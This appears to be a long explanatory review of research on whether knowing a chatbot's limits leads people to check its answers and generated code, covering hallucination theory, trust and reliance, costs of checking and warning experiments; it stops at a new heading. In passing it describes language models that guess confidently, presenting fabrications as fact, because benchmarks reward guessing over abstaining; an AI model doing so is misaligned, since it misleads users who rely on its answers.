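# Does knowing a chatbot's limits make people check its answers and its code?

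## What chatbots get wrong, and what trust and checking mean

A chatbot is a program that answers written questions in ordinary language. A coding agent edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Both run on a large language model, a program that has learned to continue text from an enormous amount of writing, and both make errors that look like correct work. The companies that offer these systems usually say so near the text box ("ChatGPT can make mistakes"), and many teachers and employers add their own warnings. Researchers have used experiments, surveys and records of real use to study whether knowing this changes what people do. Interpreting their evidence requires some idea of which limits the warnings refer to and what would count as a change.

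### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Developers train the model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the text of a very large corpus. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions as developers reward answers that people find helpful or that graders mark as correct.

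Nothing in this loop checks whether a statement is true. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, point out that the same mechanism produces accurate and fabricated content with equal confidence. A chatbot asked for a reference may write a citation whether or not the article exists. Plausible output that is false or unsupported by its sources is usually called hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe asking three popular chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. All three gave wrong answers: a term from statistics, an investment fund and a "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

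Fluent, specific detail is modest evidence that a person knows a subject, since it is hard to fake at length, but it is hardly evidence that a language model does. A model can write fluently about a subject without having learned the facts, because grammar and tone recur in every document it was trained on, while a particular date may appear there once or never.

### Errors that theory predicts

Some warnings go further and hold that hallucination is unavoidable. Two mathematical results stand behind that claim, and they establish rather different things.

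In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) represent the truth as a computable function that gives every input exactly one correct output, and a language model as any program that always finishes with an answer. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets some input wrong. Their proof uses Cantor's diagonal argument. They list every model, at every stage of its training, down the side of a table, and every possible question along the top. They then define the truth so that the right answer to question 1 differs from what the model in row 1 outputs for it, the right answer to question 2 differs from what the model in row 2 outputs for it, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one question. If the right answer to question n differs from the outputs of all the models in rows 1 to n, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

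The proof defines the correct answers in a way that guarantees the model will get some wrong. For any given model, there is some computable task that it fails, but people may not care about that task. Even if the model gets infinitely many questions wrong, these can be a vanishingly small share of the questions people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes roughly this point in its title. Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem does not apply to a model that can consult outside knowledge, such as a database or a search engine.

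Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, come closer to practice, with a lower bound on how often one kind of error occurs. Their subject is arbitrary facts, which no rule allows one to work out: who had a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. They assume training text free of falsehoods, at most one such fact per document, and a model that writes without any prompt. They also assume that no unseen statement is much likelier to be true than another, and that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. (A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain.)

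The argument starts from an old statistical estimate. The share of facts that turn up exactly once in a sample indicates how often the next fact one meets will be new. A calibrated model must therefore reserve about that much probability for statements it has never seen. It cannot tell the true ones among them from the false, and the false are far more numerous, so nearly all of the reserved probability falls on falsehoods. In the simplest version, for at least 99% of possible training sets,

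hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

where M is the share of facts seen exactly once, F the number of true facts of this kind, H the number of possible false ones, and n the number of training documents. The last two terms are small for many kinds of fact. If half of all reports about lunch occur only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

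It is less clear how much of this applies to a working chatbot. *Innovation* (2026) notes that, without a further assumption about how probabilities spread over the facts, the bound guarantees nothing once the training corpus is large relative to the stock of unseen statements. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relation between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination empirically and found that its coefficients varied considerably across kinds of model and data, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the formula. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Their bound gives no reason for errors in arithmetic, or in references to books and articles that the training text mentions repeatedly. Invented references, perhaps the most notorious hallucinations, must have some other cause, such as the model's limited capacity.

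A model can also decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. Their counterexample is a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of language, so the bound on hallucination does not apply to it.

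A chatbot that abstains to avoid wrong answers also gives fewer right ones. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that in some formal domains, a program that never gives a wrong yes or no must leave some questions unanswered even though they have a proof or a disproof. That is a worst case, but the same trade-off appears in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro answer 4,326 factual questions twice each and abstain where the two answers disagreed. Wrong answers fell from about 28% of the questions to about 9%, and right answers fell from 71% to 61%.

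Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On the same set of questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three times in four, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. SWE-bench, a well-known test of programming ability, credits a patch that passes its tests and, as Kalai and colleagues note, gives nothing for "I don't know". Developers who select models by such scores therefore favor confident guessing. So the defensible warning is that current systems will sometimes guess, and that their guesses look like their other answers.

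### Information the model lacks

Other errors occur because the model lacks information. Its training text ends at some date, called its knowledge cutoff, so it cannot reliably report later events, though it may still produce a plausible account of them. Within a conversation, it can use only what fits into its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. It also lacks a company's unwritten rules unless someone supplies them. If a programmer asks for a discount feature without mentioning that customers may never combine two discounts, the model may write code that otherwise works but lets customers combine them.

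Web search and access to project files close part of this gap. Sharpton and colleagues observe that these tools change what needs checking but don't remove the need, because a model can retrieve the right document and misread it. Search also cannot find a requirement that nobody has written down. Users of a better model might get more questions about such requirements, but the answers would still have to come from a person. The user is often the only one who can notice that a requirement is missing, so this is the limit most worth knowing about, and a notice about "mistakes" does not describe it very well.

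### Weaknesses that newer models have reduced

Much popular advice about chatbots concerns specific failings, which soon become outdated. Early in 2025, DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered "two" or "three". It miscounted because it received the word as tokens, chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

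*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which a team at Google published in November 2026, provides the best evidence of how often current models get easy questions wrong. Its 544 questions include, for example, how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each.

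Part of that fall is expected, because each extra try is another chance to make a mistake. But if errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all sixteen tries right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher, which means that errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every attempt. Users can catch an erratic answer by asking again, but that won't help when the model is consistently wrong.

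These error rates don't represent everyday use, because the team kept only questions that some model had failed between May and July 2026 and tested the models without search or other tools. Individual human raters were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions in the final set. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Someone who checks a chatbot's work where a human would be likely to slip may therefore miss the chatbot's errors. The wording of an answer also gives little sign that it is wrong. When two language models judged the failed answers, one found some expression of doubt in 19% of them and the other in 13%.

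Kelly and colleagues call the reliability floor "a moving target". On the sixteen-try measure, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. So knowledge of a chatbot's limits goes out of date. A user who learned in 2025 that chatbots cannot count letters may waste effort guarding against a weakness that has been fixed, or may see a chatbot count letters correctly and conclude that the warnings in general no longer hold.

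### Trust, reliance and checking

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will give good answers, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, acting on what the system produced. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that trust and reliance do not rise and fall together, since people also rely on a system to save time or effort. Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting correct output. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both.

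Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, define two things a person may do between reading an answer and acting on it. Skepticism is recognising that the answer may be inaccurate or may need checking, and verification is checking it against another source. They add that a person can attempt verification and still miss the error.

Suppose a chatbot gives 23:40 as the time of the last train on Sunday, but the last train leaves at 22:50. A traveller who thinks chatbots are bad at timetables, but is in a hurry and plans the evening around 23:40 anyway, has low trust and still overrelies on the answer. A second traveller is skeptical and tries to verify the time on the railway's website, but reads the weekday page by mistake, finds a 23:40 train there and misses the Sunday train. If 23:40 had been correct, a third traveller who refused to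 believe it and paid for a taxi would have underrelied on the answer.

The same distinctions apply to code. A programmer asks an agent for a routine that deletes customer accounts with no login in the past year. The code treats accounts that have never been logged into as idle, so it would delete even those opened yesterday. The programmer distrusts the agent but accepts the routine after trying it on three old accounts and seeing it work. A colleague who trusts the agent finds the fault, because the team requires her to read every line. In a survey of how much they trust the agent, the first programmer would still appear more cautious.

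Lower trust, more checking and better detection of errors are therefore separate outcomes, and measuring one does not measure the others. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all the studies they reviewed recorded reliance, while few measured skepticism directly. This gap matters because general warnings have shown weak and mixed effects, and researchers disagree about why. Even a fall in reliance is ambiguous, because users may be rejecting correct answers as well as wrong ones. If a system is right 90 times in 100 and a warned user rejects 20 answers at random, the user will on average reject two wrong answers and 18 correct ones.

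### From prompt to production

Usually only one person checks a chatbot's answer, if anyone does. Several people can handle generated code before it reaches production, the running software that users depend on. In a team, the code usually takes the following route.

| Stage | What happens | Where a person can catch an error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A programmer describes the task | The programmer can state requirements that the model has no way of knowing |
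| Generation | The agent writes the code and often runs it | The programmer can watch and interrupt, if the agent's pace allows |
| Author's check | The programmer reads the result and tries it out | The programmer can compare it with what the task was for |
| Tests | Automated programs run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones | Whoever writes the tests can cover the awkward cases |
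| Pull request | The programmer proposes the change to the shared codebase and explains it | The programmer may notice a gap while explaining |
| Review | A colleague reads the changed lines and approves or objects | The reviewer brings a second understanding of the project |
| Merge | Someone adds the change to the shared codebase | That person can still hold it back |
| Production | The software runs for real users | Engineers and customers can report the fault, perhaps after it has done harm |

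Not every project has all of these stages. Someone working alone may go from prompt to production in an afternoon. The checks are also less independent than they look in the table. If the agent that wrote the account-deletion routine also writes its tests, those tests may well use the same definition of an idle account, and they will pass. The reviewer then sees tidy code with passing tests and may never see the original prompt. To catch the mistake, the reviewer has to think of the customer who signed up yesterday and has not yet logged in.

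## Why people who expect errors may still not check

Reading generated code closely takes time and usually turns up no errors, and much the same is true of looking up a chatbot's answers one by one. A person may therefore expect errors and still leave most output unchecked, which isn't obviously a mistake. Some researchers explain this as a sensible saving of effort and others as a failure of attention or judgement, and the two groups would expect a warning to have different effects.

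### What a check costs and what it saves

Let p be the chance that this particular answer is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss from a missed error, and c the cost of the check, which is mostly time. On average, a user gains from a check when

p × d × L > c

Suppose someone has 100 chatbot answers to use at work. For illustration, assume that 5% of the answers are wrong (p), a check catches 60% of errors (d), each uncaught error costs $200 (L), and each check costs $10 (c). A check then saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $200 = $6 on average, which is less than it costs. If she checks nothing, the five errors cost her $1,000. If she checks everything, she loses $1,400, of which $1,000 goes on checks and $400 on the two errors she still misses.

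Now suppose a signal, such as a missing source, flags ten of the answers, and these ten contain four of the five errors. Checking only the flagged answers costs $100. On average she catches 2.4 errors and misses 2.6. The missed errors cost her $520, so her total is $620. She does better because p is 40% among the flagged answers and only about 1% among the rest.

A general warning can only change what she believes about all the answers together, and doesn't sort them in this way. With these numbers, a check pays once p exceeds about 8.3%. If a warning makes her believe that p is 10%, each check seems to save $12, so she checks all 100 answers and ends up $400 worse off than if she had ignored the warning. But a warning can also correct an estimate that is too low. Someone who thinks p is 1% when it is really 10% loses money by not checking. Whether the warning helps therefore depends on what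 people believed before they read it.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a fuller version of this rule. It reduces the value of finding an error by the cost of redoing the work and by the chance that the redone work is wrong too. If redoing an answer costs $30 and succeeds nine times in ten, finding an error in the example is worth $150 instead of $200. Workers in the paper's model also choose how hard to check, and each extra bit of effort finds fewer errors than the one before. Workers who are poor at spotting errors may then rationally do no checking, even if they are neither biased nor lazy, because even the first minute isn't worth it.

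A check may be worth more to the firm than to the worker who has to find time for it. Suppose a missed error costs the firm $400, of which the worker bears only $100, as rework and embarrassment. A check is then worth $12 to the firm and $3 to the worker. In the model, the quality of work can fall after a firm introduces AI, although every worker acts sensibly. It can even fall because the AI has improved, since more workers who are bad at checking then give it tasks they would have done better themselves.

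Huang and colleagues also consider workers who hold wrong beliefs about the AI. Those who overestimate it delegate too much, and those who underestimate it go back to doing tasks by hand. So a warning could reduce the number of AI errors people accept because they stop using the system, without leading them to check any more of its work.

One clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases illustrate how the model could be applied to real data, though they do not test it. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases when working alone and in 39.5% with the AI's output, but took about a third less time with the AI. If the clinician started from the AI's answer every time, as the model assumes, these figures imply that the clinician found about 9% of the AI's errors. A busy person might understandably accept the lower accuracy to save time.

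People can also choose between a glance and a thorough check. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a rule for this choice in chains of AI agents. A stronger check is worth doing only if its extra cost is less than the loss from an error, multiplied by the chance of an error and by the added chance of detecting it. Suppose a glance costs $1 and finds 15% of errors. It saves $1.50 on average, so it is worth doing. The $10 check costs $9 more than the glance but saves only $4.50 more. A user who skims every answer and looks up none of them may therefore be behaving reasonably, and would truthfully say in a survey that she checks.

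Experiments give this account some support. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) had 731 people pick the true exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. On small mazes, an explanation from the AI made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On large mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, people accepted wrong exits less often when the AI gave an explanation, especially one that was easy to follow. They also accepted wrong exits less often when a correct answer paid more. However, a maze is unusually easy to check once someone has drawn the route. The effort needed to check a factual answer may depend on where the user lives. *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that paywalled journals and expensive mobile data make routine checking slower and harder.

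The main objection is that people may never weigh whether to check. Blanchard and colleagues point out that people in a cooperative conversation seldom ask whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to. People also don't know p or d for a given answer, and working them out takes effort too.

### Doubting more and doubting better

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out a target, such as a tumour in a scan, from things that resemble it. Here the target is a wrong answer. Suppose every answer seems wrong to the reader to some degree. Wrong answers seem more wrong on average, but some right answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reader doubts an answer when it seems wrong enough to pass a threshold.

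A warning could lower the threshold, so that the reader doubts more answers of both kinds. Or it could help her to tell the two kinds apart. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures only how well she tells them apart. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people work with AI, gives the standard formula. In the terms used here, it is

d′ = z(share of wrong answers doubted) − z(share of right answers doubted)

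where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A reader who doubts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of zero.

Suppose a reader doubts 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones before a warning, and 75% of wrong answers and 33% of right ones after it. The warning has made her more doubtful, but no better at telling wrong answers from right ones. Her d′, which measures that ability, is about 1.1 both before and after. An experiment that counted only wrong answers would still treat the warning as a success.

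Suppose she checks every answer she doubts among the 100 from earlier. Before the warning, she checks 22 answers, and her total cost, including the errors she misses, is $860. After the warning, she checks about 35, and her total cost rises to about $901. The 13 or so extra answers contain less than one error, so checking them costs more than it saves. If she had instead learned to doubt 75% of wrong answers while still doubting only 20% of right ones, d′ would have risen to about 1.5 and her total cost would have fallen to about $778.

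Extra doubt can be worthwhile. If a missed error would cost a reader $2,000, she should check everything. The best level of doubt depends on how common errors are and how much harm comes from trusting a wrong answer or doubting a right one, so a reader can be too suspicious as well as too trusting.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgement, people adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. Those rates imply a d′ of only about 0.4 and a strong tendency to reject advice, although the AI was right 77% of the time overall. People like these would benefit from being better at telling good advice from bad, but a warning that only made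 them more doubtful could well do harm. However, most of these systems gave only a verdict or a probability, and people may find a chatbot's fluent paragraph harder to reject.

### Complacency and habituation

Much of the older research concerns people who monitor machines. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) describes complacency as monitoring an automated system too seldom, which leads to failures. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects both experts and novices, and Parasuraman and Manzey hold that simple practice or training does not remove it.

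Long stretches without a failure make people less watchful. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017), people become worse at detecting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them, and operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of failure. Chatbots fail far more often than that, but their users may not notice the errors and so count wrong answers as successes. A programmer who has accepted forty working changes from an agent may pay less attention to the forty-first, even if she would say that the agent makes mistakes.

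This definition is hard to apply because calling monitoring deficient requires knowing how much would be enough. By the formula above, the right amount falls as a system becomes more reliable, so someone who checks less after a long run of correct answers may simply have learned that p is low. She is complacent only if she checks less than the effort of checking and the harm from a missed error would justify in her case, and researchers seldom know either.

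It is also uncertain whether the system's reliability causes the lapse in attention. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018) found that people's minds wandered regardless of how reliable the automation was. If the same holds for chatbots, persuading users that a system is unreliable will not keep their attention on its output.

Habituation is a fading response to something that recurs without consequence, as when people stop hearing a clock. People may become habituated to the notice near a chatbot's text box, rather than to the chatbot itself, because the notice looks the same beside right and wrong answers and usually nothing happens to those who ignore it. But people may also ignore a familiar notice because they understood it the first time and found nothing in it that bears on the answer in front of them. Repetition does not always make a notice useless, since Zhou, Tu and colleagues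 (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, list persistent disclaimers among the measures that can reduce overreliance, with effects that vary by task and user.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026) argue in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that chatbots allow what they call cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts the AI's answer as her own with hardly any scrutiny. This goes further than ordinary delegation, such as using a calculator, where she still directs her own reasoning.

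Researchers tested people on seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer, with and without access to a chatbot. They had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with access to it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five. Average confidence was about 12 percentage points higher with the chatbot, even though roughly half of its answers were wrong. People who trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often, but this is a correlation, so lowering someone's trust might not make them follow fewer wrong answers.

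The main objection to the idea of surrender is that following a chatbot is usually sensible, because it is usually right. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Their participants had no reason to suspect that the chatbot was rigged, and without feedback they had little chance to find out.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to meet this objection by using questions that their chatbot nearly always got wrong. They asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. In one of the five experiments, people declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could ask it. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30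 to 76 out of 100.

Unlike the researchers, the participants didn't know that the advice was bad. Several leading models often answered most of these film questions correctly, so it was reasonable to expect a chatbot to know the answers. In one version, participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing by declining. They could therefore expect to earn money by answering whenever they were more than 50% sure, and those with AI access reported an average confidence of about 74. Given what they believed, most of them were right to answer. Their mistake was to believe the AI's answer, and a warning might correct that if it changed how people judged the particular answer and not just chatbots in general.

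People also surrender somewhat less when they have pay and feedback. In Shaw and Nave's last experiment, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. Among those who consulted the chatbot, the share of wrong advice they rejected rose from 20% to 42%, while the share of right advice they followed rose from 88% to 92%. They had become better at telling good advice from bad, with d′ rising from about 0.3 to about 1.2. But participants received the money and the feedback together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. People could also solve these puzzles by thinking harder, which doesn't help with a date or a legal citation they don't know.

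### Algorithm aversion

People may also overreact to errors. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it err "algorithm aversion". Ibrahim and colleagues treat it as a source of underreliance, which human-factors researchers also call disuse. If a warning has the same effect as a visible error, people may accept fewer wrong answers only because they use the system less.

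Shaw and Nave's results count against a simple version of this idea. Participants who received feedback saw the chatbot fail repeatedly, yet they followed its right answers slightly more often than the others did. In Berger and colleagues' data, people tended to keep their first judgement whether the AI was right or wrong, so their low uptake of good advice may not reflect aversion to AI. They might have treated a human adviser the same way. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer may matter more than having seen the AI fail, which would also help explain why people rely too much on AI in some experiments and too little in others.

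### Threat and efficacy

Research on health and safety messages offers a more practical explanation. When people receive a warning, they judge how bad and how likely the threat is and, separately, whether they can do anything useful about it. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers, which found that fear-based messages generally worked, and worked better when they also told people how to respond.

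A threat message raises a person's estimate of p or L in the formula, while advice on what to do can raise d and lower c. Suppose the user with 100 answers learns of a check that takes $5 of her time per answer and finds 90% of the errors. Checking everything now costs her $600 in total, compared with $1,000 for checking nothing, even though she still believes, correctly, that p is 5%. "Look up each case in the court's own database" is efficacy advice of this kind, but "Check important information" hardly counts, because it names no method and leaves the user to guess what is important.

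Whether the finding applies to chatbots is an open question. A health campaign can often recommend one action that suits nearly everyone, but the right way to check a chatbot's answer depends on the question, and sometimes the user has no good way to check. Zhou and colleagues observe that people who seek health information often lack the medical knowledge to verify an answer, so their real decision is whether to ask a chatbot at all.

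### How to tell the explanations apart

More than one of these explanations may be true, for different people or at different times. But they lead to different predictions, which later evidence can test.

| Explanation | What one should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | People check more when checks become cheaper or errors costlier, even if their trust stays the same | People skip checks that are nearly free when a mistake would be expensive |
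| Complacency | Checking declines over a long run of correct output, most of all when people are busy with other tasks | Checking holds steady through the run |
| Habituation | A warning works when it is new and then fades, and a changed design revives it | The warning has no effect even on first reading |
| Cognitive surrender | People who commit to their own answer first catch more of the AI's errors | Committing first makes no difference |
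| Algorithm aversion | After a visible error, people reject right answers too, without checking them | Rejections fall mainly on wrong answers |
| Threat and efficacy | A warning that includes a workable check leads to more checking than the same warning alone | Both versions work equally well |

People may skip checks to save effort or because they have stopped evaluating the chatbot's answers. These two explanations are especially hard to separate, since both lead people to accept answers unchecked. The best way to tell them apart is to look at cases where checking takes almost no effort, as when a chatbot puts a link to its source beside the answer. Many people should follow the link when the answer matters if they skip checks mainly to save effort, but the link will make little difference if they have stopped evaluating answers.

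## Experiments with general warnings and explanations of limits

The notice "AI can make mistakes" leaves out which mistakes to expect and why they happen. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether explaining a chatbot's limits makes people trust it less.

### Trust after a detailed warning

Zhou and colleagues recruited 500 US adults online and randomly assigned them to five groups. The 116 people in the baseline group saw only the usual notice at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first read a series of cards about risks. Each card named and briefly described a risk, and gave an example of a poor answer to a health question, with the reason it was poor. In one example, someone asks how to prepare for starting a family with "my partner", and the chatbot assumes that the partner is a husband.

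The four groups that read cards differed in two ways. Some read about risks of language models in general, and others about risks specific to health. Two of the groups also read why models make errors, for instance because they generate text by probability and their statements are hard to trace to a source. Everyone then looked through the same five health conversations, with answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness, and rated how much they trusted chatbots for health information.

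On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.13 in the baseline group and 2.73 among card readers, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the baseline group trusted chatbots more than about two-thirds of the card readers did. Cards about health lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than general cards did (p = .021, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time). Explaining the mechanisms may also have lowered trust a little, but the result just missed the usual .05 threshold (p = .071).

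The experiment shows that detailed cards have an effect beyond that of the notice. It cannot show whether the notice itself has an effect, because the baseline group saw it. Some of the cards' effect may be due to the setting, because the card readers had just spent several minutes on examples of bad answers and might have guessed what the researchers expected.

The cards did not make people more confident about when to use a chatbot. Zhou and colleagues had predicted that they would, but confidence averaged 3.97 in the baseline group and 3.85 among the card readers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants' comments may explain why. Many wrote that people should verify important information, but few wrote what they would verify or how. One thought that the errors made a chatbot useless unless people had "a structured way of using it". Such a result would be expected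 from a message that describes a threat but offers no workable way to check for it.

Lower confidence is not always bad, however. Before the experiment, participants answered two factual questions about language models. In the baseline group, people who knew least trusted chatbots most and were most confident that they knew when to rely on them. The cards lowered trust most among people who knew little, which brought their trust closer to everyone else's. Confidence rose only among people who knew more. Perhaps these people could use a list of risks to decide when to rely on a chatbot, while the others learned only that they had been too confident. These comparisons were exploratory, and two questions are a crude measure of what someone knows about AI.

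Some participants didn't believe the cards. "This AI gives substantially worse responses than any I have used," one wrote. Another objected to a card about sources because a chatbot "will tell me the source sometimes", which is true of chatbots that search the web. An explanation of why models make mistakes can go out of date, as advice about counting letters did, and a reader who notices one outdated claim may discount the others.

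The cards also made people less comfortable with a chatbot, relative to a search engine, for medical questions and for help with living with an impairment. But every group, including people who had read the cards, preferred the chatbot for companionship.

All of these measures concern attitudes. Each person read the cards only once, and nobody had to accept or reject an answer, look anything up or find an error. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people who trust a chatbot less also handle its answers differently.

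### Following good and bad advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, studied how 400 US crowdworkers used a chatbot's advice. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the US law-school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered once alone, then read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for being right. The researchers arranged for about half the advice to be bad. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might lack information about the user's problem. Other groups saw different designs, such as highlighting of doubtful words.

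The figures below compare the group that saw the reminder with a group that saw plain advice. They leave out cases where a person's first answer already agreed with the advice. For the jars, the result depends on how far people must move towards the advice to count as following it.

| Task | Followed helpful advice (plain → reminder) | Followed unhelpful advice (plain → reminder) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% |
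| Jars, counting any move towards the advice | 91% → 91% | 85% → 78% |
| Jars, counting moves of more than half way | 80% → 74% | 61% → 53% |
| Jars, counting only near-complete adoption | 47% → 39% | 32% → 21% |

On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder followed wrong advice less often and right advice at least as often. Their d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, rose from about 0.3 to about 0.7. With the jars, the reminder seems to have made people more reluctant to follow advice in general. If moving more than halfway toward the advice counts as following it, they followed both good and bad advice less, and d′ stayed at about 0.6.

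One possible reason is that the researchers had asked everyone not to consult outside sources, so a reminder to verify could only prompt people to think again. Thinking again can expose a mistake on a logic question, because the question contains everything needed to judge an answer. It hardly helps with estimating the number of beans in a jar from a photograph, because most of the beans are hidden.

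The gain on the logic questions is also uncertain. The researchers made a dozen comparisons to test the reminder, and the evidence for the gain comes from only one, which measured how much more often people followed right advice than wrong advice (p = .04). People who saw the reminder did not give significantly more accurate final answers than people who did not see it.

A real chatbot is usually right, so the reminder's effect on the use of helpful advice matters more than it did in the experiment. If 90 of 100 pieces of advice were helpful, then with the half-way figures for the jars, a reminder would make people ignore about five more helpful pieces and less than one more unhelpful piece. With the figures for the logic questions, people would follow four or five more helpful pieces and about one fewer unhelpful piece. Neither change in the use of helpful advice was statistically significant,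 so the experiment cannot show which result is more typical.

A classroom trial weakly supports the result from the logic questions. *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, reports on 199 students in a Canadian database course who completed an assignment with a tutor built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in the spring of 2024. For some, the tutor ended each reply with a warning about its limits and a request to double-check. The students answered a difficult question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. The tutor handled the question badly, and its help lowered their marks by an average of 0.10 out of 1. Marks fell by 0.05 among students who saw the warnings and by 0.14 among the others, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = .06).

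Because the tutor's advice was mostly poor, this trial can show only that students accepted less of its wrong advice. A student who ignored everything the tutor wrote would have done even better. The warnings did not measurably change how much students said they trusted the tutor, even if they did protect some students' marks. Students who saw the warnings wrote slightly longer messages, averaging 26 words compared with 22, perhaps because they explained their reasoning more fully. One student asked questions that challenged the tutor's first answer, but a word count cannot show how many others did so.

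The classroom results also suggest that low trust may achieve little. Before the assignment, the students rated their trust in chatbots' accuracy at only about 3 on a seven-point scale. Yet after using the tutor, they were on average almost a point more confident in answers that had become worse.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, found no effect of a warning on whether 186 fourth-year medical students changed their diagnoses. Each student chose between two diagnoses for each of three patients, then read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, in favour of the other diagnosis. Half saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, with advice to check important information. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

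This is weaker evidence against warnings than the paper's title suggests. The students took only about half as much of the advice as people take in comparable experiments, so a warning had little room to reduce that amount. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that the warning halved or doubled the odds of students changing their diagnosis. The researchers had written every case to fit both diagnoses, so neither choice was wrong, and the trial cannot show whether warned students would reject bad advice more often than good. Among students who kept their first diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning wrote why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others (p = .059). If this difference is real, the warning made some students think harder about a decision they would have made anyway.

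### Believing what a chatbot writes

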